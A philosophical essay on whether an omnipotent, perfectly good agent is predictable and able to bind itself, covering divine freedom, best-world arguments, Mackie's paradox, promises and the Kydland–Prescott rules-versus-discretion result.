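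If the agent's goodness is essential, there is no possible world in which it floods the valley without good reason, and the people below could not have a better guarantee. But the agent then has the power to flood them wrongly only in the sense that the water would come if it chose to send it, and it could not possibly make that choice. Anyone who thinks that having a power requires being able to use it will say that the agent lacks this one.

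Morriston suggests that believers who want the full guarantee could say that God is necessarily good and has as much power as this allows, which is still enough to create the world and defeat evil. Hill recommends a similar view and argues that a believer who adopts it gives up very little. People who hold this view agree with those who still call God omnipotent about exactly which acts God can perform, so both would give the people in the valley the same advice.

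## What goodness settles when there is one best option, several, or none

People whose valley a perfectly good agent could flood know that it will not do so without good reason, but they may still have no idea what it will do. What it does depends on its options as well as its goodness. If one option is best, a perfectly good agent seems certain to take it. If several are equally good and better than the rest, goodness does not determine which of them it will take. If every option has a better alternative, it is hard to say what goodness requires.

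Philosophers usually discuss these cases by imagining God choosing which possible world to make actual. They assume that God can rank worlds by overall value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on divine freedom notes that the same problems arise for smaller choices, so they would also apply to an agent deciding how to save a village.

### One best option

Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, argues that if there is a best world that God can create, God has to create it. He cites Leibniz's view that anyone who does less good than he could must be short of either wisdom or goodness. A perfect being lacks neither, so it could not create a worse world, and it could not decline to create anything. Rowe concludes that nobody would have grounds for thanking God for the world. (Senor disagrees. He imagines an aunt whose upbringing leaves her unable to resist sending generous presents,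 and thinks her nephew should still thank her.)

In *Possibilities for Divine Freedom*, Kittle (2016) describes a parallel argument from rationality. A perfectly rational God would know every reason and give each its proper weight, so he would always do the most rational thing, even when nothing moral was at stake.

These arguments are a problem for people who think freedom requires alternatives, but they support the claim that the agent can be stable. If the agent faces the same situation twice and the same option is best each time, it will act the same way both times.

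Robert Adams, whose work on Leibniz's idea of moral necessity came up earlier, denies that a good creator must choose the best. Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, argues that God has no obligation to the creatures in the best possible world to create them. If he creates a lesser world instead, they never exist, so he has not wronged them or even been unkind to them. Anyone he has wronged must be in the world he did create. Adams thinks God could create a lesser world with three features:

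- None of its creatures would have existed in the best possible world.
- No creature's life is so miserable that it would have been better for that creature never to have existed.
- Every creature is at least as happy as it would have been in any other world in which it could have existed.

The creatures in such a world seem to have no complaint. Someone might still object that choosing a lesser world shows a defect of character. In *Is Motivated Submaximization Good Enough for God?*, Kraay separates this objection from the claim that the choice wrongs someone. Adams answers the objection by saying that the choice could show grace, which he defines as a disposition to love that does not depend on the merit of the person loved. He compares God to a man who breeds goldfish when he could have bred cats or dogs, and who does nothing immoral or irrational even though dogs may be more excellent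 than goldfish.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most critics have not been persuaded by Adams's argument. Erik Wielenberg suggests that a creator who chose a lesser world might show grace but would lack the virtue of pursuing good things in proportion to their value. Rowe thinks that Adams shows at most that God has no *duty* to create the best world. Creating it might go beyond duty, as giving away a kidney does. A perfect being would presumably do the better thing even if no one could blame it for doing less.

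Rowe's reply is convincing if perfect goodness means goodness that nothing could surpass. But even if Adams is right, his argument gives a good agent much less freedom than it seems to, because it works only when the choice determines who will exist. Once the agent has created 300 villagers, it cannot excuse letting 100 of them drown by pointing out that the other 200 are happy. The 100 already exist, and they would have been better off if it had saved them. Adams's creator might therefore be unpredictable in choosing whom to create but still quite steady in how it treated them afterwards.

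### Whether the best world is the only possible one

If God exists in every possible world and necessarily creates the best, it is hard to see how any other world could be possible. Things could have been different only if God had allowed it, and God necessarily would not. Philosophers call this result modal collapse. In its most extreme form, only one world is possible, so it is trivially the best, and even the number of leaves on a particular oak tree is as necessary as the truths of arithmetic.

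Thomas Morris accepts part of this reasoning. He calls God "a delimiter of possibilities", because if a necessarily good God exists, many things that seem possible are not. Rowe gives the example of a world in which nearly all creatures suffer so much that it would have been better for them never to have existed. We can imagine such a world without contradiction. But if any world that exists must have been created by a necessarily perfect being, this one is impossible.

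Rowe points out that the argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that the terrible world is possible can conclude that no necessarily perfect creator exists. Theodore Guleserian has made a similar argument against belief in God, from the intuition that some possible worlds are worse than others. Which conclusion a person draws depends on whether she is more confident in God's existence or in her sense of what is possible.

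A good agent with unlimited power is not enough to cause modal collapse. If an omnipotent agent exists in only some possible worlds, there are others in which it never interfered and things went differently. Even a God who exists necessarily might start a random process without determining its outcome, or let people choose freely. His own contribution would then be the same in every world, but the number of leaves on the oak tree could vary. This constant contribution is enough for stability, since a villager can know whether the agent will hold up the dam even if the number of leaves could have been different.

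### Several equally good options

Leibniz denied that a wise agent would choose between exactly equal options. In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*, one of his letters to Clarke, he calls a will without motive "a Fiction" and says that if two incompatible things are equally good, God will produce neither.

This seems to lead to paralysis when two options are equally good. Buridan's ass, halfway between two identical bales of hay, starves because it has no reason to prefer either. But Leibniz thought that God never faces such a choice. God would have no reason to put three exactly similar bodies in one order rather than another, so he does not make exactly similar bodies. Leibniz also tells of a gentleman who claimed, in the garden at Herrenhausen, that he could find two leaves perfectly alike. Princess Sophia challenged him to do it, and he searched for a long time without success.

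Leibniz was willing to revise his view of space for the same reason. If space existed independently of bodies, God could have reversed the whole universe from east to west, and he would have had no reason to prefer either arrangement. Leibniz concluded that space is only the order of bodies among themselves, so the two arrangements are the same. He also told Coste that the universe cannot be split into two equal and similar halves, as an ellipse can, so even Buridan's donkey never faces a perfectly balanced choice.

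In *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply*, Clarke answers that scales with equal weights cannot move because they are passive, but an agent can move itself. He imagines God making two identical cubes of matter. God may have a very good reason for wanting both to exist, and they cannot exist without one being behind the other, so God simply puts one behind. Clarke adds that if Leibniz were right, God could not create any matter, since the smallest solid particles could be exactly alike.

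Wolf explains that Clarke let God's mere will break ties only when several options were equally good and none was better, so God would never choose something worse than the best. In such a tie, doing nothing would be a failure to do what is best, because every tied option is better than nothing. Watts makes a similar point in *Freedom of Will*, where he says that an agent may have a sufficient reason to choose one of two equal things but no reason to choose this one in particular. A woman with two identical loaves and a hungry child has an excellent reason to hand over a loaf, but no reason to prefer either one.

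The American theologian Jonathan Edwards sided with Leibniz. In *Some further objections against the moral Necessity of God's Volitions considered*, he discusses two perfect spheres that differ only in location. He thinks it makes no sense to ask why God did not swap them, just as it makes no sense to ask why the first of two identical thunderclaps was not the second. He also warns against dismissing small differences, because if Newton's laws hold everywhere, every atom affects the whole material universe, and the effects may eventually become important.

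Edwards has a good answer to the case of the spheres, but he does not show that ties are impossible. A small difference may have large effects without making the results better or worse overall. If moving an atom would give one country a fine summer, and leaving it in place would give another country an equally fine one, God still has no reason to prefer either. This makes Clarke's view more plausible. His view implies that an agent can be perfectly wise and good even if nobody could work out from its wisdom and goodness exactly what it will do.

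Some options may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes William Mann's example of Teresa, who must choose between serving the dying poor in Calcutta and having a successful opera career. Suppose neither life is better. If they were exactly equal, one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would make the opera career the better choice, which seems absurd. Edwards's advice to look for small differences doesn't help, because Teresa could find any number of them and still have no better option.

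### Choosing when goodness does not decide

Philosophers have suggested several ways a good agent might make such a choice, and some would make its conduct much more regular than others. Suppose that every year for a century an agent can restore either a coral reef or a forest, and that neither is ever better than the other.

The agent could choose at random, which Lloyd Strickland argues would be rational for God. If it gives two options equal chances, anyone forecasting its choices will be right about half the time, however long they study it. The agent could also just pick one. In 1977, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described picking as what people do when they have no reason to prefer one thing to another, as when they take one of many identical tins from a supermarket shelf. Picking need not be random, since a shopper may always take the nearest tin. But if this is only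 a habit, the shopper would lose nothing by taking a different tin tomorrow.

Some philosophers think such choices are poor examples of divine freedom. David Mason compares them to a coin toss, and Edward Wierenga complains that God would be free only when it did not matter what he did. Their complaint is fair if the options are duplicates, but less fair when applied to Teresa's choice, which matters a great deal to her and to the people of Calcutta even though neither option is better.

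Another suggestion is that the agent has a brute preference, one with no reason behind it. It might just like reefs more than forests. Leftow, who has defended this view, accepts that God might have no reasons for his preferences but thinks it is still more rational to act on them than to ignore them and choose arbitrarily. A brute preference would produce a clear pattern for as long as it lasted. An agent choosing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of restoring the reef ten times in a row, so someone who saw this would have good evidence that the agent preferred reefs. However, goodness would do nothing to preserve the preference, because the agent's reasons would stay the same if it suddenly came to prefer forests.

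Alexander Pruss proposes that certain features of an option might impress God. If the colours of the reef impress the agent, this explains why it chose the reef over the forest. It may also help us predict other choices, since we might expect the same agent to favour bright birds over dull ones. But the forest has impressive features too, such as its age. Pruss's account lets us understand each choice after the agent has made it, but it allows colour to impress the agent this year and age to impress it next year.

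Leftow and Paul Draper have also suggested that such choices could express God's personality. This would produce the widest pattern, because a personality affects many kinds of choice. A playful agent might restore the reef, invent the platypus and give Saturn its rings. Someone who had seen only the platypus could reasonably guess what the agent would do about the reef. Of these proposals, personality is the best source of consistent conduct where goodness doesn't settle the choice. But it works only if the personality lasts, and goodness cannot guarantee that, since a playful agent and a solemn one could be equally good.

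### No best option

Many philosophers think there is no best possible world. Aquinas held that God could always create a better one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this now appears to be the dominant view among analytic philosophers of religion. Swinburne's perfectly good God, as mentioned earlier, would in that case just do something good. Rowe thinks that such a God could not exist:

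1. For every world that God could create, there is a better one that he could create instead.
2. If an omniscient being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a morally better being.
3. There could not be a morally better being than God.
4. So God does not create any world.

Rowe thinks God could not avoid this problem by creating nothing, because it is better to create a good world than to create none. He concludes that if there is no best world, there is no perfect being.

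Norman Kretzmann and Thomas Morris reply that nobody can fairly criticise God for failing to do the impossible. If there is no best world, God's failure to create one no more shows a lack of goodness than his failure to draw a round square shows a lack of power. Rowe agrees, but his complaint is that God did less good than was possible for him.

To show why the excuse is inadequate, Rowe imagines numbering the good worlds in order of value. World 1 contains a single moment of pleasure, felt by some lower animal, and each later world is one degree better than the one before. An omnipotent being sees how much better world 1,000,000 would be but creates world 1, and defends its choice by saying that there was no best world to create. Rowe thinks this defence is hopeless, and he seems to be right.

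But the example shows only that some choices are too poor for a perfectly good being, and Rowe needs the stronger conclusion that every choice is too poor. Bruce Langtry rejects this conclusion. He argues that, under a correct moral theory, an agent who has to choose one item from an endless series of better and better ones should satisfice, which means choosing something good even though better things are available. The agent therefore cannot be at fault for every possible choice. Langtry thinks God would choose a world far better than those that are only just good enough not to disappoint.

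Satisficing is more plausible when there is no best option than when there is one. A doctor who could cure a patient completely, without sacrificing anything, would need to justify stopping when he was well enough to walk. But if she could always make him a little healthier, she would have to stop at some point or treat him forever. Kraay has argued that divine satisficing is unintelligible, but an agent that refused to satisfice in this situation could not choose at all.

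### A creator who uses a random device

Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder tried to refute Rowe's second premise with a story about a creator called Jove. As Rowe reports it, Jove is omnipotent and omniscient and wants to create a good world, but he knows there is no best one. He numbers every good world and lets a randomising device choose, and it selects world 777. Another creator, Juno, does the same and gets world 999. Juno's world is better than Jove's, but she was only luckier, not morally better. So a creator can make a surpassable world without being morally surpassable.

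Rowe accepts this about Juno and introduces a third creator, Thor, who will not settle for any world numbered 800 or lower while better ones are available. Thor's device selects world 888 from the rest. Rowe thinks Thor is better than Jove because Thor has higher standards. There could always be another creator with still higher standards, such as one who insisted on at least world 5,000, so no creator is unsurpassable.

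The Howard-Snyders object that Thor is irrational. If he rejects world 777 because there are better worlds, he should reject world 888 for the same reason, and he will never create anything. Rowe answers that Thor rejects only worlds below the standard he finds acceptable. This makes Thor coherent but leaves him with no explanation of why his standard is 800 rather than 801.

The random device saves Jove from having to choose a world, but he then has to choose a device, and there is no best device either. No device can give infinitely many worlds an equal positive chance, as we saw with the number of stars an agent might create, so he has to decide which worlds to favour. Suppose he gives world 1 a chance of 1/2, world 2 a chance of 1/4, world 3 a chance of 1/8, and so on. The average result will be only world 2, and the device will almost certainly never pick world 777. He could improve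 the device by adding 1,000 to every result, but he could then improve it again by adding another 1,000.

None of this makes Jove or Thor unstable. Thor might keep the same standard for a million years and never create a world below it. If Rowe is right, Thor is not perfectly good, but people could still depend on his standard.

### When stopping costs little and when it costs a lot

How much an agent loses by settling for a good enough option depends on how the values of its options increase. Suppose option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, so option 2 is worth 0.5 and option 10 is worth 0.9. There is no best option, because the next one is always better, but every option is worth less than 1. An agent that chooses option 1,000 gets 0.999, so no other option is worth even 0.001 more.

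A good agent could reasonably adopt the policy of never giving up 0.001 or more in value. It would then choose option 1,000 or a later one. An observer who knew the policy could not predict which option the agent would choose, but she would know that it would be worth at least 0.999 and less than 1. For most purposes, this is as useful as knowing the option.

Now suppose that option *n* is worth *n*, as in Rowe's series of worlds. An agent that chooses option 1,000 could have had 1,000,000 more by choosing option 1,001,000. Whatever it chooses, there is another option that is better by any margin, however large. It can still have a threshold, as Thor does, but it cannot defend the threshold by saying that options above it would add little value.

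These two series put the options in the same order, so the difference between them is real only if the *size* of a gain means something. Decision theorists usually define that size by which gambles an agent would accept. Suppose an agent can have option 1,000 for certain, or toss a fair coin and get option 1 on heads and option 2,001 on tails. If option *n* is worth *n*, the gamble is worth (1 + 2,001)/2 = 1,001 on average, so an agent that maximises average value will take it. If option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, the gamble is worth only about 0.5 on average, so the agent will choose option 1,000, which is worth 0.999.

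A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's preferences. It is bounded above if there is a number that no outcome's utility exceeds, as in the first series, and unbounded above otherwise. Unbounded utility creates a further problem for Jove. Suppose his device has a 1/2 chance of selecting world 2, a 1/4 chance of selecting world 4, a 1/8 chance of selecting world 8, and so on. Each result contributes 1 to the average (2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4, 8 × 1/8), so the average is infinite. This is a version of the St Petersburg game, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century.

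Every world the device can select has a finite value, so whatever it selects, Jove would expect to do better by ignoring the result and using the device again. If he always does what has the highest expected value, he will never accept a result. His values have not changed, but he cannot carry out a decision to accept whatever the device selects.

An agent with bounded utility avoids this problem, because no gamble can be worth more to it than the upper limit of its utility. But it must be almost indifferent between some very different outcomes. If option *n* is a world with *n* happy people, an agent that values it at 1 − 1/*n* will think a world with a million happy people is less than 0.001 better than a world with a thousand. Many people would hesitate to call that agent perfectly good.

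### When every step is an improvement

An agent can also go wrong by making many small choices that are each for the best. Suppose an agent is preparing a world, and each extra day of preparation makes the world a little better. If the agent takes another day whenever this would improve the result, it will prepare forever and never create anything. This is true for both series of values, since in both the next option is always better.

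A small penalty for each day of preparation gives the agent a best option in one case but not in the other. Suppose each day lowers the value by 0.0001, perhaps because the creatures have to wait. If a world prepared for *n* days is worth 1 − 1/*n* before the penalty, the gain from one more day soon falls below 0.0001, and the best plan is to stop on day 100, with a net value of 0.98. If the world is worth *n* before the penalty, each day still adds far more value than the penalty removes, so the agent still has no reason to stop.

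In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discuss a similar case in which the total value at stake is limited. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She wants as much apple as she can get, but she cares much more about staying in the Garden of Eden. She may stay if she takes finitely many slices, but she must leave if she takes infinitely many.

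Whatever Eve does about the other slices, she does better to take any given slice, because one more slice cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. But if she takes every slice, she loses the Garden for one apple. Her trouble therefore comes from having infinitely many decisions to make, and bounded utility would not prevent it.

A good agent in Eve's position would have to judge whole plans as well as each act. Taking no slices, a thousand or a million would all be acceptable plans, although there is always a slightly better one. Taking every slice would not be acceptable. Goodness can therefore rule out some plans and favor others without determining which slices the agent takes. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think that Eve should bind herself to a finite number of slices if she can. If she cannot, a plan to stop after a thousand may not help her, because after the thousandth slice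 she will have as good a reason to take the next one as she had to take the first.

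## Whether an agent that can undo anything can bind itself

Eve would keep her place in the Garden if she could bind herself to stop after a thousand slices. A man who expects to drink too much can bind himself by giving his car keys to a friend. This works because the friend can refuse to give them back, but an omnipotent agent could take the keys anyway or make a new set. If an agent can undo whatever it does, it is hard to see how its own promise or law could bind it.

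### Mackie's paradox

Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, asked whether an omnipotent being can make rules that bind itself. If it can, it stops being omnipotent once it makes them, because there are then things it cannot do. If it can't, there is already something it cannot do. Mackie thought this was practically the same as asking whether an omnipotent being can make things it cannot afterwards control. He was attacking the idea that God gave people wills too free for him to control, but the paradox does not depend on free will. A mechanic can build a machine she cannot control, so the question makes sense, and Mackie thought any difficulty in answering it must come from the idea of omnipotence.

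The paradox resembles the one about the stone, and the same replies are available. A contingently omnipotent agent can make a rule that binds it and lose some of its power, while for an essentially omnipotent agent such a rule is as impossible as the stone. Someone might object that weaker agents can make rules they cannot break, so the task is possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that avoid this objection by defining omnipotence in terms of results instead of acts. An omnipotent agent could bring it about that *some* rule binds its maker, for instance by getting a king to make a rule that binds him, but no one could bring it about that a rule binds an essentially omnipotent agent.

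These replies may successfully defend the idea of omnipotence, but they do not help anyone who wants a guarantee from the agent, because an agent that cannot lose its power cannot reassure people by giving some of it up.

Mackie's solution came from a similar puzzle about whether the British parliament could pass a law that forbids future parliaments to nationalise the banks, and also forbids them to repeal that law. He distinguished first-order laws, about what people may do, from second-order laws, about what the legislature itself may do. A parliament with unlimited authority to make second-order laws can reduce its successors' authority to make first-order ones, so later parliaments are not guaranteed unlimited first-order authority.

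He then divided omnipotence in the same way. First-order omnipotence is unlimited power to act, and second-order omnipotence is unlimited power to determine what powers to act things have. An agent could have first-order omnipotence forever, but then it could never limit its own power to act. It could instead have second-order omnipotence for a time and use it to give up some of its power to act. Mackie concluded that nothing that lasts through time can be omnipotent in a sense that includes both.

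In *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Suber compares this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between two kinds of omnipotence. A legislature with *continuing* omnipotence can never reduce its own power, while one with *self-embracing* omnipotence can limit itself irrevocably. Suber doubts that these distinctions dissolve the paradox. He argues that a new rule forbidding what an old rule allowed is inconsistent with the old one, even if the old rule authorised the change. This worry is reasonable if a new law has to follow logically from an old one. It is less serious for powers, because an agent can, without contradiction, be able to do something on Monday and unable to do it on Tuesday. For example, a singer can lose her power to sing by shouting until she ruins her voice.

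### Giving up a power or having a reason not to use it

Suppose the omnipotent agent that lives above a valley promises the villagers never to flood it. It could make sure of this by giving up its power to flood the valley. Or it could keep the power and have a conclusive reason not to use it.

If the agent gives up the power but can still give itself any power it likes, it can recover the one it gave up, so it has to give up the ability to recover it too. The villagers would then be safe because the agent was weaker, but they might lose protection from natural floods, which an agent with no power over water could not hold back. The agent could instead appoint a guardian strong enough to stop it. This would work only if the agent could not control the guardian, so it would be another way of giving up omnipotence.

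People who make promises usually keep the power to break them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thought that a person who makes a promise binds himself by creating an obligation. He compared promising with commanding, because someone who commands directs what others will do, and someone who promises directs what he will do for another person. A woman who promises to lend her brother £50 can still spend the money, but she now has a reason not to. An agent can bind itself in this sense without losing any power, so Mackie's paradox does not arise.

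This kind of binding works only if the agent cannot remove the reason. In *Normative powers and theism*, Pruss (2017) considers whether God could create an obligation just by willing it. A man who promises to dance a jig creates an obligation for himself. God can make a basket without weaving it, so perhaps he could also create the man's obligation without the promise. The man might then fail in a duty he could not have known about, which Pruss thinks cannot be right. He suggests that obligations depend partly on the nature of whoever has them, so God cannot simply will them into existence.

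If God could create obligations by willing them, he could presumably cancel his own in the same way, so his promises would bind him only for as long as he liked. An agent can therefore bind itself by a reason only if it cannot decide what counts as a reason. Swinburne accepts this limit because he thinks the most general moral truths are necessary, but voluntarists about goodness do not. Pruss notes that if people ought to keep promises only because God commands it, it is hard to explain why God ought to keep his.

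A promise can bind an agent more firmly than a private resolution, because the agent can drop a resolution whenever it likes, but normally only the person who receives a promise can release the agent from it. In *Promises' Limits, Covenant's Promise*, Alimi (2025) argues that only something like a divine covenant could have all the features of an ideal promise. He also thinks that seeing some covenants as promises helps explain how people can be entitled to demand that God be faithful to them.

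Not every promise gives a conclusive reason to keep it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should stop to save a drowning child on the way, even if that makes them late. An omnipotent agent would rarely face this problem, because it could save the child and still be on time. It might still regret a promise if people's free choices made it harmful to keep. For example, it might promise an army to a young king who later becomes a tyrant.

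### Promises that God cannot break

Some Christians want a stronger guarantee than God's having a reason to keep his promises. Geach (1973) argues in *Omnipotence* that Christianity requires absolute faith in God's promises, especially the promise that God will one day deliver the whole human race. God must therefore be able to do what he has promised, or people might wipe themselves out through war or pollution before he could save them. He must also be unable to break his word. But breaking one's word is logically possible, so Geach concludes that Christians should not believe that God can do everything logically possible. Geach prefers to call God *almighty*, meaning that God has power over all things and that nothing can frustrate his will.

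Faith may not need this much. The friends of the woman who keeps secrets trust her completely, although she could tell one. Geach could reply that their trust is not absolute, because they rely on her not to do something she could do.

Christians who want to keep calling God omnipotent could answer Geach as Senor answered Funkhouser, that God has the power to break a promise but cannot bring himself to use it. Wielenberg makes a similar point with a Hercules who is strong enough to lift any stone but cannot grip one that is too slippery. Both assume that God can have a power he could not possibly use.

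Theologians sometimes say that a promise does not limit God. First Things' *God of Promise* describes a view on which God is so self-determining that he can even determine himself by making a commitment to creatures. This explains how God can make a promise freely, but not why he could not later determine himself differently, which is the worry Kilcullen raises about Ockham's God.

### Changing one's mind in answer to prayer

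If God never changed his plans, prayer might seem pointless. In *Divine Eternity*, Mawson gives the biblical example of Abraham, who haggles with God over the destruction of Sodom. God means to destroy everyone there, but Abraham's pleas lead him to let Lot escape. Similarly, members of a church may believe that God healed their friend Smith because they prayed for him. But if it was best for Smith to recover, it seems a good God would have healed him anyway.

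Open theists reply that people's requests can change what God has most reason to do. They think God exists in time and does not know for certain what people will freely choose. He always intends to do what is good, but his more specific intentions depend on how people behave. Suppose two gifts would be equally good for a woman, and God intends to give her whichever she asks for. When she asks for one, he forms the intention to give it to her. His plans have changed without any change in his character, so he is still immutable in the weaker of Swinburne's two senses.

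Mawson thinks this view gives up too much. If God had known all along which gift the woman would ask for, he would have intended all along to give it to her, so open theists have to say that he did not know. Such a God might do something he reasonably expected to help her and find that it did not. Mawson concludes that whether this God did any good would depend partly on luck. Similarly, he could promise to give the woman what she asked for, but not that she would be glad she had asked for it.

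Mawson prefers a God who is outside time and knows every prayer without waiting for it. Mackie had already pointed out that a timeless God would avoid his paradox. Such a God never has to hold himself to an earlier decision, because none of his decisions is earlier than any other. But he would not exercise his power at any particular time, and Mackie doubted that we could meaningfully call this power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many philosophers think a cause must come before its effects, in which case a timeless agent could not cause anything.

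If God exists in time, it matters how he has bound himself. Abraham's pleas would have been useless if God had made himself unable to spare anyone in Sodom, but if God only had a reason to destroy the city, Abraham could give him a better reason to spare someone. God could then spare Lot without wronging anyone, because nobody had a right to Lot's death, whereas someone to whom God has made a promise has a right to what he promised. But a merciful God may find it hard to deter people with threats, because they have less reason to behave well if they know he always relents when someone pleads with him.

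### When a good agent abandons its best plan

Good governments face a similar problem. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined a policymaker that knows the effects of its actions and has a fixed goal that everyone agrees on. They showed that if it does what is best at each stage, given the situation at that stage, the overall result can still be worse than if it had followed a rule. Before this result, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, there seemed to be little reason to make policymakers follow a rule, because they could always choose a desirable policy without one.

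This happens because what people do today depends on what they expect the policymaker to do tomorrow. The best plan takes this effect into account. But by tomorrow, people have already acted, so the policymaker no longer has any reason to consider it. The policymaker then departs from the plan, and people who understand its position expect this from the beginning.

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once people have built them, it is best to protect them with dams. The government can announce that it will never build dams, but if people know it will give in, they will build houses anyway. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, it would be best to let every company make it, but if inventors expect this, they have less reason to develop new drugs.

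Their main example is inflation. In a simple model of this kind, *p* is the actual rate of inflation, *e* is the rate people expect, and *W* is the welfare of society:

*W* = 2(*p* − *e*) − *p*²/2

The term 2(*p* − *e*) is the benefit of surprise inflation. When firms and workers set prices and wages in advance, unemployment falls if inflation is higher than they expected. The term *p*²/2 is the harm that inflation does whether or not people expect it.

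Suppose the policymaker announces that inflation will be 0 and everyone believes it. Welfare is 0 if it keeps its word and 2 × 2 − 2²/2 = 2 if it chooses inflation of 2, so a policymaker that cares only about welfare will break its word. It will not go above 2, because the extra harm would then be greater than the benefit of the extra surprise.

But other people can do the same calculation. They expect inflation of 2, the policymaker chooses 2, and nobody is surprised. Welfare is then 2 × 0 − 2²/2 = −2. The policymaker could still choose 0, but this would make things worse, because inflation would be lower than people expected and unemployment would rise. The table shows welfare in each case.

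| | Actual inflation 0 | Actual inflation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect 0** | 0 | 2 |
| **People expect 2** | −4 | −2 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the policymaker raises welfare by 2 if it chooses inflation of 2 rather than 0. Because it is free to do this, people expect inflation of 2, and welfare is −2. If it could choose only 0, people would expect 0, and welfare would be 0.

The policymaker is unstable only because its resolution to keep inflation at 0 does not last. Its values stay the same throughout, and Kydland and Prescott point out that it considers the effects of each decision on the whole future, so it is not short-sighted. It is not greedy either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says that citizens have always complained about greedy rulers, and finds Kydland and Prescott's result more surprising because it holds even in a society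 of identical households.

### How an omnipotent agent could avoid the problem

An omnipotent agent would not need to worry about inflation or dams, since it could create jobs directly and hold back floods itself. It would have this problem only if it wanted something that depended on other people's expectations. Suppose the agent wants the villagers to look after their own dam, because it values their independence. It warns them that it will not save them if the dam fails. They would repair the dam if they believed this, but they know that a good agent would not let them drown, so they don't bother. If their choices are free in the libertarian sense, even an omnipotent agent cannot make them freely repair it.

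The agent might be able to control what people believe instead. In the inflation model, it could make everyone expect 0 each year, then choose 2 and get welfare of 2. This would require power over people's minds and a willingness to deceive them. An honest agent would have to give people a good reason to believe it.

An agent that can undo anything could bind itself by caring enough about keeping its word. Suppose it regards breaking its word as a loss of *k*. Breaking its word would raise welfare by 2, whatever people expect, so it will keep its word if *k* is greater than 2. If people know this, they will expect inflation of 0, and welfare will be 0 instead of −2. The agent can still choose inflation of 2 but has a conclusive reason not to. However, *k* has to be greater than anything the agent could gain by breaking its word, so a *k* of 3 would not be enough if the gain were 50.

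An omnipotent agent may also have power over its own values. If so, before people formed their expectations, an agent that cared only about welfare would have a reason to start caring about keeping its word. It could later stop caring, but like a mother who would not take a pill to stop loving her baby, it would have no motive to. Stopping would lead it to break its word, and it would by then see that as too great a loss.

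Concern for its reputation might also be enough to bind the agent. Suppose that once the agent breaks its word, people always expect inflation of 2. Breaking its word then produces welfare of 2 in the first year and −2 in every later year, so the total after three years is −2, compared with 0 if it had kept its word. Even an omnipotent agent would therefore have a reason to be trustworthy, as long as it cared enough about later years and could not make people forget.

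Finally, the agent could be unable to change its resolve. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker would do better if someone compelled it to keep prices stable, but nothing outside an omnipotent agent could compel that agent to keep a commitment. The agent would have to give up the power to reconsider or have had an unchangeable will from the start. In either case, it would not have complete power over its later choices.

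An agent that binds itself also needs people to know it has. If it can now choose only 0 but people still expect 2, welfare will be −4, which is worse than if it had never bound itself.

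## What a less capable observer can predict

People who know that an agent's values will last may still fail to predict what it does. A mother's concern for her three-year-old may never waver, but the child is still surprised when she takes him to the dentist. An all-powerful, all-knowing agent would surprise adults in the same way.

### From character to action

An observer who wants to predict an agent's actions from its character has to know what it values and which reasons apply to the case. If she knows that an agent is kind, and thinks that holding up a failing dam would be the kind thing to do, she will expect it to hold up the dam. The agent's stability supports only her belief that it will be kind, and she could still be wrong that holding up the dam is the kind thing to do.

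Suppose she is 99% sure that the agent is good, but allows a 30% chance that there is a decisive reason against holding up the dam which she cannot see. A good agent will hold up the dam unless there is such a reason. If the agent isn't good, she thinks it is as likely to hold up the dam as not. The probability that it does so is then

0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.698

or about 0.70. Becoming completely certain that the agent was good would hardly change this figure. If she learned enough about dams to reduce the chance of an unseen reason to 10%, on the other hand, the figure would rise to about 0.90. Nearly all her doubt comes from her own ignorance.

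If the dam bursts, she learns little about the agent. A good agent would let this happen 30% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, so her confidence that the agent is good falls only from 99% to about 98.3%. If the same thing happened at other dams, and the unseen reasons were independent, it would take nine floods in total to lower her confidence to about 50%.

These results depend on the 30% figure, and it is not clear how she could arrive at it, because she would have to estimate how many reasons she has never thought of.

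### Reasons that nobody can see

Philosophers have debated this kind of estimate mainly in discussing the problem of evil. In 1979 Rowe described a fawn that dies in a forest fire. Nobody can think of a good that would justify God in letting it suffer, so Rowe inferred that there probably isn't one, and therefore that God probably doesn't exist. Philosophers call the first step a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

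Sceptical theists reject the inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, they hold that even if God exists, people should doubt their ability to predict his plans, which an atheist can also accept. Stephen Wykstra, who revived the view in 1984, compared people trying to understand God to a one-month-old infant trying to understand its parents. Michael Bergmann makes the more modest claim that we have no good reason to think the possible goods and evils we know of, or the known connections between them, are representative of all there are.

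Hudson (2014), in *The Father of Lies?*, illustrates the point with companies he hires to look for rabbits in his garden. The first looks for twenty minutes and reports none, and he refuses to pay. Another searches 60% of the garden, which seems good enough until he notices a tarpaulin too heavy for the searchers to lift, where a rabbit would probably be hiding. In the same way, God's reasons for the worst evils may be too complicated for people to grasp, however carefully they have examined simpler reasons.

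On this view, the observer may have no basis for choosing 30% over any other figure. *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (2014) explains that for sceptical theists the probability is "inscrutable", meaning that nobody can reasonably call it high, low or middling. If the chance of an unseen reason could be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that the agent holds up the dam could be anything from 0.995 down to 0.005. The observer would still be 99% sure that the agent was good, but she could infer almost nothing from this about what it would do.

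### Whether a good God could deceive people

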